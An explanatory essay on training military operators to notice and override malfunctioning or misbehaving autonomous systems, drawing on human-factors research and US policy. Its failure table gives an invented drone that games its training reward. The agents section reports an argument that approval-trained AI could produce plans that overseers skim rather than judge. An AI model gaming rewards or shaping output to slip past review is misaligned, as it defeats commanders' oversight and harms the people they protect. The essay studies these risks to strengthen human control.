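# Training soldiers to recognize and override malfunctioning or misbehaving autonomous systems

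## What operators supervise and how autonomous systems go wrong

Armed forces use machines that find targets, steer themselves and in some cases fire with little human help. There is usually a person at the console whose job includes noticing when the machine is wrong and stopping it. An override is any human act that stops, changes or takes over what the system is doing, such as a veto, an abort, a change of mode or a shutdown. Training soldiers for this means teaching them how a system normally behaves, how it fails, and how to respond in the seconds or minutes they have when it fails.

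The problem is older than current AI. Patriot, a US Army air and missile defense system, entered service in January 1984 with a mode in which it fires unless someone halts it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an Army engineering psychologist, describes what followed, including fratricide, the military term for attacking one's own or allied forces by mistake. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Overriding a machine can also be a mistake, since a crew that stops a working system may let a real missile through.

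### From operating to supervising

Air defense moved away from manual control early. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes how gun crews put up a "curtain of steel" and fired at whatever threatened them. Missiles were too expensive to use that way, so from the mid-1950s commanders had to pick the best-placed unit to fire one or two missiles at each attacker, and computers were introduced to help them choose. A later command system, Missile Minder, recommended which unit should take which threat. Patriot then moved some of that decision logic into the weapon itself.

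Under manual control, a person works the equipment directly, sees the result and corrects it. Under supervisory control, the person instead sets goals, watches the machine run the task and steps in when needed. The engineer Thomas Sheridan came to this idea through spaceflight. Signals to a distant craft can take minutes or hours, too long for anyone on the ground to steer it, so he proposed dividing control between the ground and the craft's own computers. In the general scheme that grew out of this, the operator uses one computer, which accepts commands and displays results, and that computer directs a second one, which runs the process. The operator normally has no direct contact with the process. This makes the machine's mistakes harder to catch, because most of what the operator knows comes through the same machine that may be malfunctioning.

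Sheridan lists five tasks that remain for the person: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from experience. Because the machine does the routine work, the person mostly handles cases for which nobody has written a rule, which are also the hardest to practice.

A generic air defense battery has a radar, a control station and launchers. The radar detects an object, and the computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars). The crew add information from outside sources, such as a radio warning or a flight plan. If the decision is to shoot, the launcher fires. The crew can still abort the interceptor while it is in the air.

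In semi-automatic mode, the computer can do nearly all the work leading up to an engagement, but an operator must authorize each one, so the operator is *in the loop*. In automatic mode, the same sequence runs, but the system fires unless the operator halts it, so the operator is *on the loop*. These two arrangements are adjacent levels on Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level six, the operator has a limited time to veto it.

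Switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode is a large change, even though the two are only one step apart on the scale, because it reverses the effect of doing nothing. If a crew fails to act because it is distracted, confused or cut off from headquarters, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode but in automatic mode shoots at whatever the computer has classed as a threat. Hawley adds that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all-or-none, with few "decision leverage points" at which operators can influence an engagement already under way.

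Forces accept this for speed. Ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for a person to approve each stage. The US Army's air defense manual therefore splits the work by target, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in what the manual calls manual mode, where the computer still detects and tracks but a person decides when to fire. They typically engage ballistic missiles in automatic mode. So one crew can have two quite different jobs in a single shift, depending on what the radar picks up.

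### The official vocabulary

US policy on these weapons dates from November 2012, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, from autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further intervention once someone activates them. It defines operator-supervised weapons as autonomous weapons designed to let a person intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur." Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous and "on the loop" with operator-supervised.

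The hardware does not determine which of these an operator faces. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but an operator still makes the final call on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. Operators may also supervise something that is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, a soldier who checks a target list on a screen has much the same supervisory job as one who watches a launcher.

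Two standards recur in the policy debate. The American standard requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve or watch every engagement. The other, meaningful human control, is a contested standard under which people, not machines, should effectively decide on the use of force. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, 42 states backed it in a joint statement in September 2025. Neither phrase has an agreed definition, and American diplomats explained in 2016 that theirs was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment varies with the setting.

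The directive's wording may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. No updated text appears to have been made public by early December 2026.

### What a failure looks like from the console

The Department of Defense defines failure broadly, as any actual or perceived loss of intended function. It lists causes ranging from human error and coding mistakes to jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield." Sorting failures by cause suits an engineer or investigator, but an operator in the middle of an engagement sees only a display, so sorting them by how they appear there is more useful for thinking about overrides. All the examples in this table are invented. A "track" is the computer's running record of one object.

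| Failure | Example | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware or sensor fault | A cooling pump stops and the radar shuts down. | A warning light and a blank screen. This usually announces itself. |
| False or misclassified track | A charter plane in a steep descent appears as a ballistic missile. | An ordinary missile symbol. This looks like normal operation. |
| Rigid logic meeting an unusual case | A rule labels as hostile any aircraft that is outside the safe corridor and sends no identification signal. A damaged friendly jet with a dead transponder takes the shortest way home. | The rule working as written. This looks like normal operation. |
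| Mode error | The night crew switches to automatic during a missile alarm. The day crew takes over in the belief that the system is in semi-automatic mode. | A normal display with a small mode label. This looks like normal operation until a missile launches. |
| Jamming or deception by an enemy | A transmitter feeds a drone false satellite-navigation signals, and the drone drifts two kilometers off its route. | Jamming tends to show as noise or a lost link. Deception shows as a smooth, plausible picture. |
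| Learned system pursuing something its users did not intend | A scout drone earned points in training for every vehicle it reported. Sent to watch a road, it keeps returning to a crowded parking lot. | Healthy status lights and a stream of reports. This looks like normal operation, even like success. |

Hardware faults and crude jamming are the failures operators are most likely to notice, but even a hardware fault can stay hidden. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whose work Hawley and colleagues draw on, pointed out that an automatic controller can mask a fault by correcting for it. If a drone's motor weakens, for example, the autopilot speeds up the other motors to keep the drone level. The operator sees nothing wrong until the autopilot can no longer compensate, which is a bad time to take over. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to signal that they were drifting toward failure instead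 of hiding it.

The display may show no sign that a track is false. The evidence is then in other sources, such as a flight schedule, a second radar or a radio call, and the operator needs a reason to check them.

Engineers call rigid logic "brittle" when it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Brittleness depends as much on the operating environment as on the code. According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode took its engagement logic from Safeguard, a system built to counter the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. That logic made sense for Safeguard but became brittle in Patriot, which operates at lower altitudes in cluttered airspace, where misidentification is considerably more likely.

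Failures also combine, as in the 2003 Patriot shootdown of a US Navy F-18, when radar interference produced a false track and the commander either did not know or had forgotten that his batteries were in automatic mode.

Learned systems, whose behavior comes from examples or trial and error rather than from rules a programmer wrote, can go wrong in two ways that operators could easily confuse. One is misclassification. Battlefields vary more than any training data, as Brookings stresses, so a learned classifier will meet objects unlike anything it trained on, and the operator gets a false track like any other. The other is pursuing the wrong goal, as the parking-lot drone does, even though its classifications may all be correct. The operator can't detect this by looking up a written rule, because none exists. Instead, the operator has to know what the commander wanted and compare it with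 what the drone is doing.

The table includes both malfunctions, in which a part, sensor, link or program does not work as designed, and misbehavior, in which the system works as built but does something its users did not intend. Self-tests can catch malfunctions because they compare a machine with its specification, but they would find no fault in the cases of the friendly jet, the forgotten mode switch and the parking lot. A course built around fault lights and error codes would therefore leave soldiers unprepared for most of the cases in the table.

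### The five steps of an override

If the charter plane appears as a ballistic missile while the battery is in automatic mode, the operator has to complete five steps to prevent the shot.

1. **Notice.** Something does not fit. The track began at an odd height, or no launch warning came over the radio.
2. **Diagnose.** The track may be false, or the missile may be real and the radio faulty. The operator need not know why the radar is wrong, but has to know enough to choose the right remedy.
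3. **Decide.** If the operator halts the engagement and the missile is real, it lands on the people the battery is there to protect.
4. **Act.** The operator holds fire or changes the mode. If the interceptor has already left, the remaining option is to abort it in flight.
5. **Confirm.** The operator checks that the launcher has stood down, or that the interceptor has received the abort command.

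The five steps happen in sequence, so their delays add up while the time available stays fixed, and a failure at any step means the override fails. If the steps were independent, a crew that got each one right 90 percent of the time would complete all five only about 59 percent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). Real steps are not independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a crew can do well when drilled on each step separately and still fail at a large share of overrides.

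Different failures disrupt different steps. A false track keeps the operator from noticing that anything is wrong. Jamming is easy enough to notice, but if it cuts the link to a drone, the operator can send an abort command and never learn whether it arrived. Mode error affects both the diagnosis and the remedy. An operator who mistakes automatic mode for semi-automatic mode will think that withholding approval is enough to prevent a launch, even though the system doesn't need approval to fire.

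Official requirements cover some of these steps better than others. The Department of Defense requires interfaces that give transparent feedback on system status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off, which helps operators notice a problem, act on it and confirm the result. It also wants a capability to disengage or deactivate systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior." The White House defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Diagnosis and decision come between monitoring and corrective action, and they depend far more than the other steps on what the operator knows. The department's directive relies largely on training to provide that knowledge, and the training must teach operators the limits of a system's autonomy under realistic conditions, including enemy action.

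Confirmation is easy to neglect because it comes after the operator seems to have done the job. Hawley and colleagues ask for unambiguous feedback on every control action, with as little delay as possible. They also ask that it always be clear whether the person or the computer is in charge.

### Errors of trust and the loss of skill

Operators with a working display, a working switch and enough time can still err through automation bias, which means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, for instance by approving a shot at a charter plane because the screen labels it a missile. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the machine gave no alert. These errors happen partly because people who rely on automated decisions pay less attention to sources that contradict them, according to research that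 Hawley and colleagues summarize.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's output when it is right. After a week of false alarms, a crew may dismiss a warning about a real missile. In experiments also summarized by Hawley and colleagues, John Lee and Neville Moray found that trust recovers slowly after automation fails, so false alarms could distort a crew's judgment for some time after engineers have fixed the cause.

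Telling soldiers to be more suspicious should reduce automation bias, but it will increase algorithm aversion unless they also get better at telling good outputs from bad ones. The goal is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is in the current situation. A Patriot operator with calibrated trust might rely heavily on the computer during a missile barrage but much less when the sky is full of friendly aircraft.

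Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work. For armed forces, failing to acquire a skill is more troubling than losing it. Bainbridge suggested in 1987 that automated industries might be "riding on the skills" of people who had once run the process by hand, and she wondered where the next generation of operators would learn those skills.

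## The case that trained operators are a reliable safeguard

Optimists argue that over-reliance on machines comes largely from how organizations prepare people, so organizations can reduce it. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita call automation bias a tractable problem and trace it to the user, the technical design and the organization. Armed forces have unusual control over the organization and considerable control over the user, because they decide who sits at the console, what that person practices, which mode is the default and what happens to someone who stops a launch by mistake.

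People who consider trained operators a reliable safeguard can judge them by a standard close to the Department of Defense's, which is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives." The department adds that this does not mean minimizing risk by never firing. The standard does not require training to prevent every accident, which Kahn and colleagues say a human in the loop cannot do.

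### From known limits to a timely override

The argument starts with testing, which can show operators when a system is likely to fail. Suppose, in an example with invented numbers, that engineers find a battery's computer tends to mistake descending aircraft for missiles whenever a second radar is transmitting nearby. One missile track in five is false when the second radar is on, compared with one in 1,000 when it is off. An operator who checks every track with the second radar off will make about 1,000 checks for each false track found, and nobody keeps that up for a whole shift. An operator who knows about the flaw can save the careful checks for when the second radar is on, and will find about one false track in every five checks.

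Even very good operators do badly without this kind of knowledge. Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 Max airliner to help stabilize the plane and prevent stalls, but did not explain the change well to pilots. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. As Kahn and colleagues recount, US accident investigators found that the pilots had not responded as Boeing assumed they would when it rated the hazard.

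Operators also need realistic practice, because reading about a flaw is different from recognizing it at 3 a.m. Instructors insert a false track into a routine simulator run without warning, and the crew has to complete every step from noticing it to confirming that the launcher has stood down. Instructors also need to include simulated tracks of real missiles that look odd, because a crew that practices only on false alarms will learn to hold fire, which replaces automation bias with algorithm aversion.

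Certification then keeps people who cannot do this away from the console. It should expire because skills fade, and lapse when a software update changes how the computer classifies tracks. By contrast, Kahn and colleagues note that Tesla provided no training or certification with a December 2023 software update, only a written summary that drivers could skip. The update, part of a recall of two million cars, was meant to keep drivers attentive while the driver-assistance system steered. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users.

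If all this works, the operator has calibrated trust in the system. In the example, the operator relies on the computer until the second radar comes on, then checks its output against another sensor. The crew can override the computer quickly because they decided in advance what would count as suspicious and what to do about it.

Instructors can teach operators to recognize a flaw only after testers have found it. This seriously limits training for learned systems, whose failures are harder to list in advance. But some habits, such as seeking a second source before firing, also seem to help against faults nobody has found yet, provided there is a second source and time to consult it.

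### What the rules require

Directive 3000.09 contains most of this argument as official policy. Each system must have its own training, doctrine and procedures. It must also have clear on-off procedures and an interface that trained operators can understand, for instance one "clearly indicating what actions operators need to perform" and which ones the system will perform. The military services must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures, and must review that training periodically. Commanders in the field must use the weapon in keeping with that training.

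Training is also a condition of deploying many new autonomous weapons. Before one is fielded, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that its interfaces, doctrine and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment. The legal review and the safety tests are on the same checklist.

The checklist has gaps, though. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attack do not need the senior review, as long as they select only equipment, not people, as targets. This exemption covers missile defense with Patriot and its Navy shipboard counterpart, Aegis, where crews have the least time to override anything. The services must still certify those operators. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on notification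 of these waivers (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws).

A bigger gap, at least for overrides, is that the services certify only that operators have had training. The directive sets no minimum hours or pass mark and does not require a test in which the system fails without warning, so a service could set a demanding standard or a very weak one.

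Outsiders have had trouble checking which autonomous weapons have been through the Pentagon's review. Officials repeatedly declined to discuss the matter, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report by a congressional watchdog that found military AI projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. Those guidelines are broader than the training rules in Directive 3000.09, but the finding is a reason not to assume that forces do everything their policies require.

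Officials have also described the directive as stricter than it is. It does not require a human in the loop, but a department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under it a human operator "has always been in the loop," and that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command. Michael Horowitz, whose office oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). If operators are responsible for lawful use, training them matters more, because it is hard to justify holding them responsible for errors that nobody prepared them to catch.

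All these provisions date from January 2023. The White House memorandum ordered an update by September 3, 2026, which still does not appear to be public, although the department could have issued it without releasing it. A Senate panel has meanwhile approved its own rules, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Nobody outside the government can yet say whether the training clauses will survive. The memorandum also ordered a national security AI curriculum, due within 120 days, that covers the capabilities and limitations of current systems, so the administration is at least not hostile to training.

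The closest international equivalent is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It is not legally binding. It says that people who use military AI or approve its use should be trained to understand a system's capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgments that fit the context. The training should also reduce the risk of automation bias, a term the US directive does not use. The declaration has no inspection or certification scheme, so each state judges for itself whether its training is good enough.

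### Patriot and Aegis

If training and organization matter as much as this view holds, two forces with similar machines but different habits should make different mistakes. Kahn and colleagues test this by comparing the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems let the crew identify tracks by hand, and both have equivalents of semi-automatic and automatic modes.

The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default. Critics faulted its air defense training for "rote drills" that left little room for judgment, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust the system. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war, including its friendly fire incidents. It found fault with the operating philosophy and protocols as well as the displays and software. In some of those incidents, the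 system was in semi-automatic mode and a person in the loop approved the engagement of a wrongly identified track.

The Navy tended to rely on its crews. Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the equipment that queries an aircraft's identification signal may itself be faulty. If no reply comes back, the manual recommends getting as many friendly aircraft as possible to the contact. The case for trained operators depends on this kind of instruction, which teaches the crew a limit of their equipment and a way to check the contact. But the manual also says that if time is short and no correct reply arrives, the crew must assume the contact is an enemy. A well-trained crew following that rule with no time to check would treat a friendly jet with a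 dead transponder as an enemy, just as a computer with a rigid rule would.

The comparison is good evidence that an organization shapes how its people use a machine, but weaker evidence that training makes them reliable, partly because the machines differ. Kahn and colleagues list three separate sets of automatic rules for handling tracks in Aegis, which the crew can switch on separately or together, and a single automatic identification mode in Patriot. Some of what looks like better Navy training may therefore be better Navy controls, which would fit Hawley's complaint that Patriot's automatic mode is all-or-none. There is also no error rate for either system, only a handful of accidents in different wars, with different air traffic and threats.

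### What high-reliability organizations do

Broader evidence comes from high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work for long periods with far fewer accidents than expected. Researchers first studied them on aircraft carriers, and hospitals later adopted the idea. Kahn and colleagues describe its premise as follows: people will keep making mistakes, so an organization should change the conditions they work in.

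On an aircraft carrier, jets land on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel, weapons and sailors, many barely out of their teens. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who studied US carriers in the 1980s, found several practices that kept this workable. Crews train constantly because so many members rotate out each year. They watch one another's work and confirm critical settings aloud, such as the tension of the cables that catch landing aircraft. Even the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without first asking a superior and without being punished for a false alarm. This last practice is the most relevant to overrides because it removes a strong personal reason to hesitate.

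Nuclear submarines rely more on formal qualification. Reactor operators train on working reactors or simulators before they join a crew, qualify again on their own boat, and then drill repeatedly on simulated faults. Outside examiners, rather than the captain, come aboard to grade the crew on these drills. The Navy applies similar discipline to hardware. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, it created SUBSAFE, a program that requires documented proof that a hull and the systems that keep water out meet their specifications. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. That record is impressive, but it is stronger evidence for inspecting equipment than for training people to doubt a display.

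Critics reply that such organizations are rare and expensive. The carrier studies partly address the first objection, because carrier crews are young and constantly changing, so their reliability can't depend on a small supply of exceptional people. The objection about cost is harder to answer. A military can afford outside examiners and frequent simulator time for a few dozen missile batteries that fire interceptors worth millions of dollars. The same training is much less affordable for an army that gives cheap attack drones to every platoon and updates the software every few weeks.

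Carriers and reactors also have two advantages that missile defense lacks. First, their crews get frequent feedback. A carrier may land dozens of jets in a day, so its crew soon learns whether its habits work, while an air defense crew can go years without a real engagement and gets nearly all of its feedback from simulators. Second, stopping is usually safe. Waving off a jet uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, so the Navy can tell everyone on deck to stop first and explain later. A missile crew given the same instruction would eventually let a real missile through.

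The Navy has had accidents with Aegis too. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that the system had tracked correctly. Defenders of training can fairly say that the crew didn't rely too much on the system, since they would have done better to trust its data. But the accident still counts against the stronger versions of their view, because the Navy had taught its people to put their own judgment first, and under extreme stress that judgment was worse than the computer's.

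## The case that people supervise automation poorly even when trained

Many researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, doubt that training can make operators a reliable safeguard. They agree that training helps, but they think people are badly suited to watching a machine that is nearly always right. They expect even a well-trained operator who mostly watches to miss failures that someone doing the task by hand would catch.

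### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known version of this argument is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mostly about industrial plants. Designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable. But they can automate only the parts of the job they know how to specify, so the operator keeps the rest. As the automation improves, the remaining cases become rarer and harder, and the operator gets less practice at them. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a person has to take over, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice.

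A plant installs a computer to weigh more factors, faster, than a person can, so the person monitoring it can't check its decisions step by step in real time. Bainbridge thought the operator could at most judge whether a decision looked acceptable. In air defense, for example, an operator can't recompute a missile's trajectory in a few seconds, but can ask why a missile has appeared when nobody reported a launch. That check is useful, but much weaker than verifying the computer's work.

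Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. But she saw limits to what training could do, since instructors can't rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen. She also found it ironic to train operators to follow procedures and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the procedures lack.

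Her paper makes an argument and reports no experiment of its own. Laboratory work on attention, awareness and trust supports much of that argument, though the evidence is not always as strong as her claims.

### Attention during long watches

According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She cited Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who began studying the problem during the Second World War because radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were missing contacts. Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours. It normally moved one step every second, but 12 times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps. The volunteers had to report these double jumps. They missed about 16 percent in the first half hour and about 26 percent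 in the second. After that the miss rate hardly rose, reaching 28 percent in the last half hour.

Bainbridge called monitoring for unlikely abnormalities "humanly impossible," which is stronger than Mackworth's numbers justify. His volunteers got worse quickly and then leveled off, still catching nearly three-quarters of the jumps at the end. But they had 24 signals an hour to keep them alert, while an air defense crew may go months without seeing a dangerous error. Crews therefore probably do worse than the volunteers, though the clock test can't show by how much.

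Bainbridge recommended alarms for rare events that operators must notice quickly, but she asked who would notice when the alarm itself stopped working. An alarm is also little help against a false track, because the computer that would raise it is the one that has misread the radar. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

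### Losing the picture

Operators also need situation awareness, which human-factors researchers define as perceiving what is around them, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Building it takes time. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been monitoring and suddenly has to act doesn't have that time.

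Endsley and Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. The experiment compared five arrangements: the person decided alone, the program gave advice, the program acted if the person consented, the program acted unless the person vetoed it, or the program decided alone. Then the program failed and people had to decide without it. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Under full automation, people still perceived the basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had shifted from actively working things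 out to passively taking in information.

If the same thing happens at a missile console, an observer would have trouble noticing it, because the operator could correctly report a track's height and speed without realizing that no real missile would appear there.

For *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber had 30 people run a simulated control task at various levels of automation, which occasionally failed. Having the system carry out decisions helped most while everything worked, but it left people worse at recovering when the automation failed. Having the system choose between options was associated with better awareness and lower workload. The effects of automation therefore seem to depend on which tasks designers automate as well as how much they automate.

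### Learning not to check

Checking a reliable machine takes effort and almost never finds a fault, so people gradually stop checking. Researchers call this complacency, although it is often a sensible use of limited attention.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the standard demonstration in 1993. Volunteers in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The volunteers had to catch any faults it missed. They caught about 33 percent of these when the system's reliability stayed constant throughout the session, and about 82 percent when it rose and fell every ten minutes. When they had nothing to do except watch the gauges, they caught nearly all of them. The volunteers could evidently do the checking, but they stopped because steady automation gave them little reason to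 look and their other tasks drew their attention away, as radios, reports and other tracks would on a military watch.

People can also accept a wrong answer from an automated system. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) describes a 2008 experiment by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in which an automated aid diagnosed faults while participants handled several tasks at once. About half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Yet the aid also improved their performance at diagnosing faults and answering messages. Given those results, a commander could reasonably keep the aid while accepting that the person using it is a poor defense against its mistakes.

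### Whether experts do better

Defenders of training can reasonably object to much of this evidence, because many of the experiments gave students or other volunteers simple tasks for an hour or two. These participants had no crewmates to check them and little at stake, and they usually didn't know when the machine was likely to fail. A certified air defense operator should know that, and it is the main thing defenders of training want to teach.

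The findings on complacency and automation bias have held up best for experts. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. This is the most serious evidence against the optimists, though newer kinds of training could do better than those researchers had tried by then. Experts also take other shortcuts. In a 2007 study that Chen and colleagues summarize, airline pilots under time pressure decided faster and less accurately because they did not use all the available cues.

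Expertise seems to help more with situation awareness. Hawley and colleagues cite research from fields similar to air defense in which highly skilled people kept track of a situation with less effort than others and regained their understanding of it faster after an interruption. They therefore recommended more skilled operators as one remedy, alongside better design.

The case is weaker on vigilance. Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance from anyone who monitors automation, including trained crews. That judgment deserves weight because Hawley has more than 35 years of experience with air defense systems, but it is not a measurement of how much trained crews miss.

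### The dangerous middle ground

Following the design researcher Donald Norman, Hawley places systems like Patriot on a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and fully reliable automation. These systems need supervision because they make mistakes, but they are too automated for people to supervise well. He expects them to stay there for the foreseeable future.

Suppose a battery's computer misidentifies 100 out of 10,000 tracks, and an alert crew catches 90 of those errors, so 10 get through. Engineers then improve the computer until it misidentifies only 10. The crew now sees errors so rarely that it catches just 3, and 7 get through. Cutting the computer's errors by 90 percent has reduced the errors that get through by only 30 percent.

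That is still an improvement. The middle ground is more dangerous than one would expect from the better computer, but not necessarily more dangerous than manual control. In this example, even if the crew stopped catching errors altogether, the battery would do no worse than before. It would do worse if commanders responded to the better computer by using the battery in more crowded airspace or staffing it with less experienced crews. Hawley reports that the Army reduced its crews' experience and training after Patriot's apparent success in 1991.

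Hawley warns that an automated system operated by an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. But he is "no longer sure" what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work.

### Who takes the blame

Operators who can't reliably catch a machine's errors may still be blamed for them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often blame an accident on the nearest operator, even when that person had little control over the system. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator similarly absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

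One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level the operators needed, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water, so they overrode the automatic safety system and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission identified systemic problems but also wrote that only "human failures" had turned a minor incident into a major one.

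The operators' override made the accident much worse, and Elish does not claim they were blameless. But she argues that blaming them drew attention away from the people who designed the control room and the managers who tolerated faulty equipment for weeks. Hawley made a similar objection after Patriot shot down the Navy F-18 in 2003. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had not stopped the engagement, but Hawley thought this was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

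Better training would not automatically fix this and could make it worse. After an accident, a force can cite the operator's certificate as proof that the operator should have known better, even if the display gave no sign of trouble. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. They hold that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognize a problem and enough control to act on it. Training can provide much of that understanding, but it can't give operators a control that the system lacks.

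### Overseeing AI agents

A newer version of the argument concerns AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer." People who approve an agent's requests all day stop reading them closely. They also hand over the demanding parts of the work, so they lose, or never acquire, the judgment they need to check it.

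Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, who had too little to do, a person overseeing an agent is often overloaded because the agent produces plans and results faster than anyone can review them. A soldier who has to approve hundreds of target nominations in a shift would be in much the same position.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, this training could produce agents whose plans are easier to skim and harder to judge. Bainbridge worried that operators would get worse while the machine stayed the same, but here the machine could also change in ways that make its errors harder to catch.

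The paper takes a position and reports no new experiment, and it presents the feedback loop as a possibility. Its evidence comes mostly from civilian users. Experienced programmers, for instance, tend to trust that an agent will follow its stated plan. One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person is supposed to authorize. That difference is a reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

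### Remedies other than more training

Researchers who take this view mostly want to change the operator's job. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), treats brittleness and opacity as design problems that operators can't solve, because the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. It therefore calls for certification before the military awards a contract. Hawley similarly complains that most serious evaluation happens when a system is nearly complete and there is rarely time or money to redesign it.

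Better displays are the least controversial remedy. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (2021), an essay for a NATO air power center, Cowen and Williams, two employees of a defense contractor, argue that no amount of training can make up for confusing displays that hide what the automation is doing. Like Bainbridge, they want the system to show the problems it is compensating for and how fast those problems are growing. They still recommend regular practice with critical events.

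Another remedy is to give operators something to do. Cowen and Williams prefer to keep operators in the loop rather than on it, except when there is almost no time. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand briefly each shift. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. An air defense operator could do this by classifying an aircraft track before the computer's label appears. This would take a few seconds, which the operator can probably spare against a slow aircraft but is much less likely to have against a ballistic missile.

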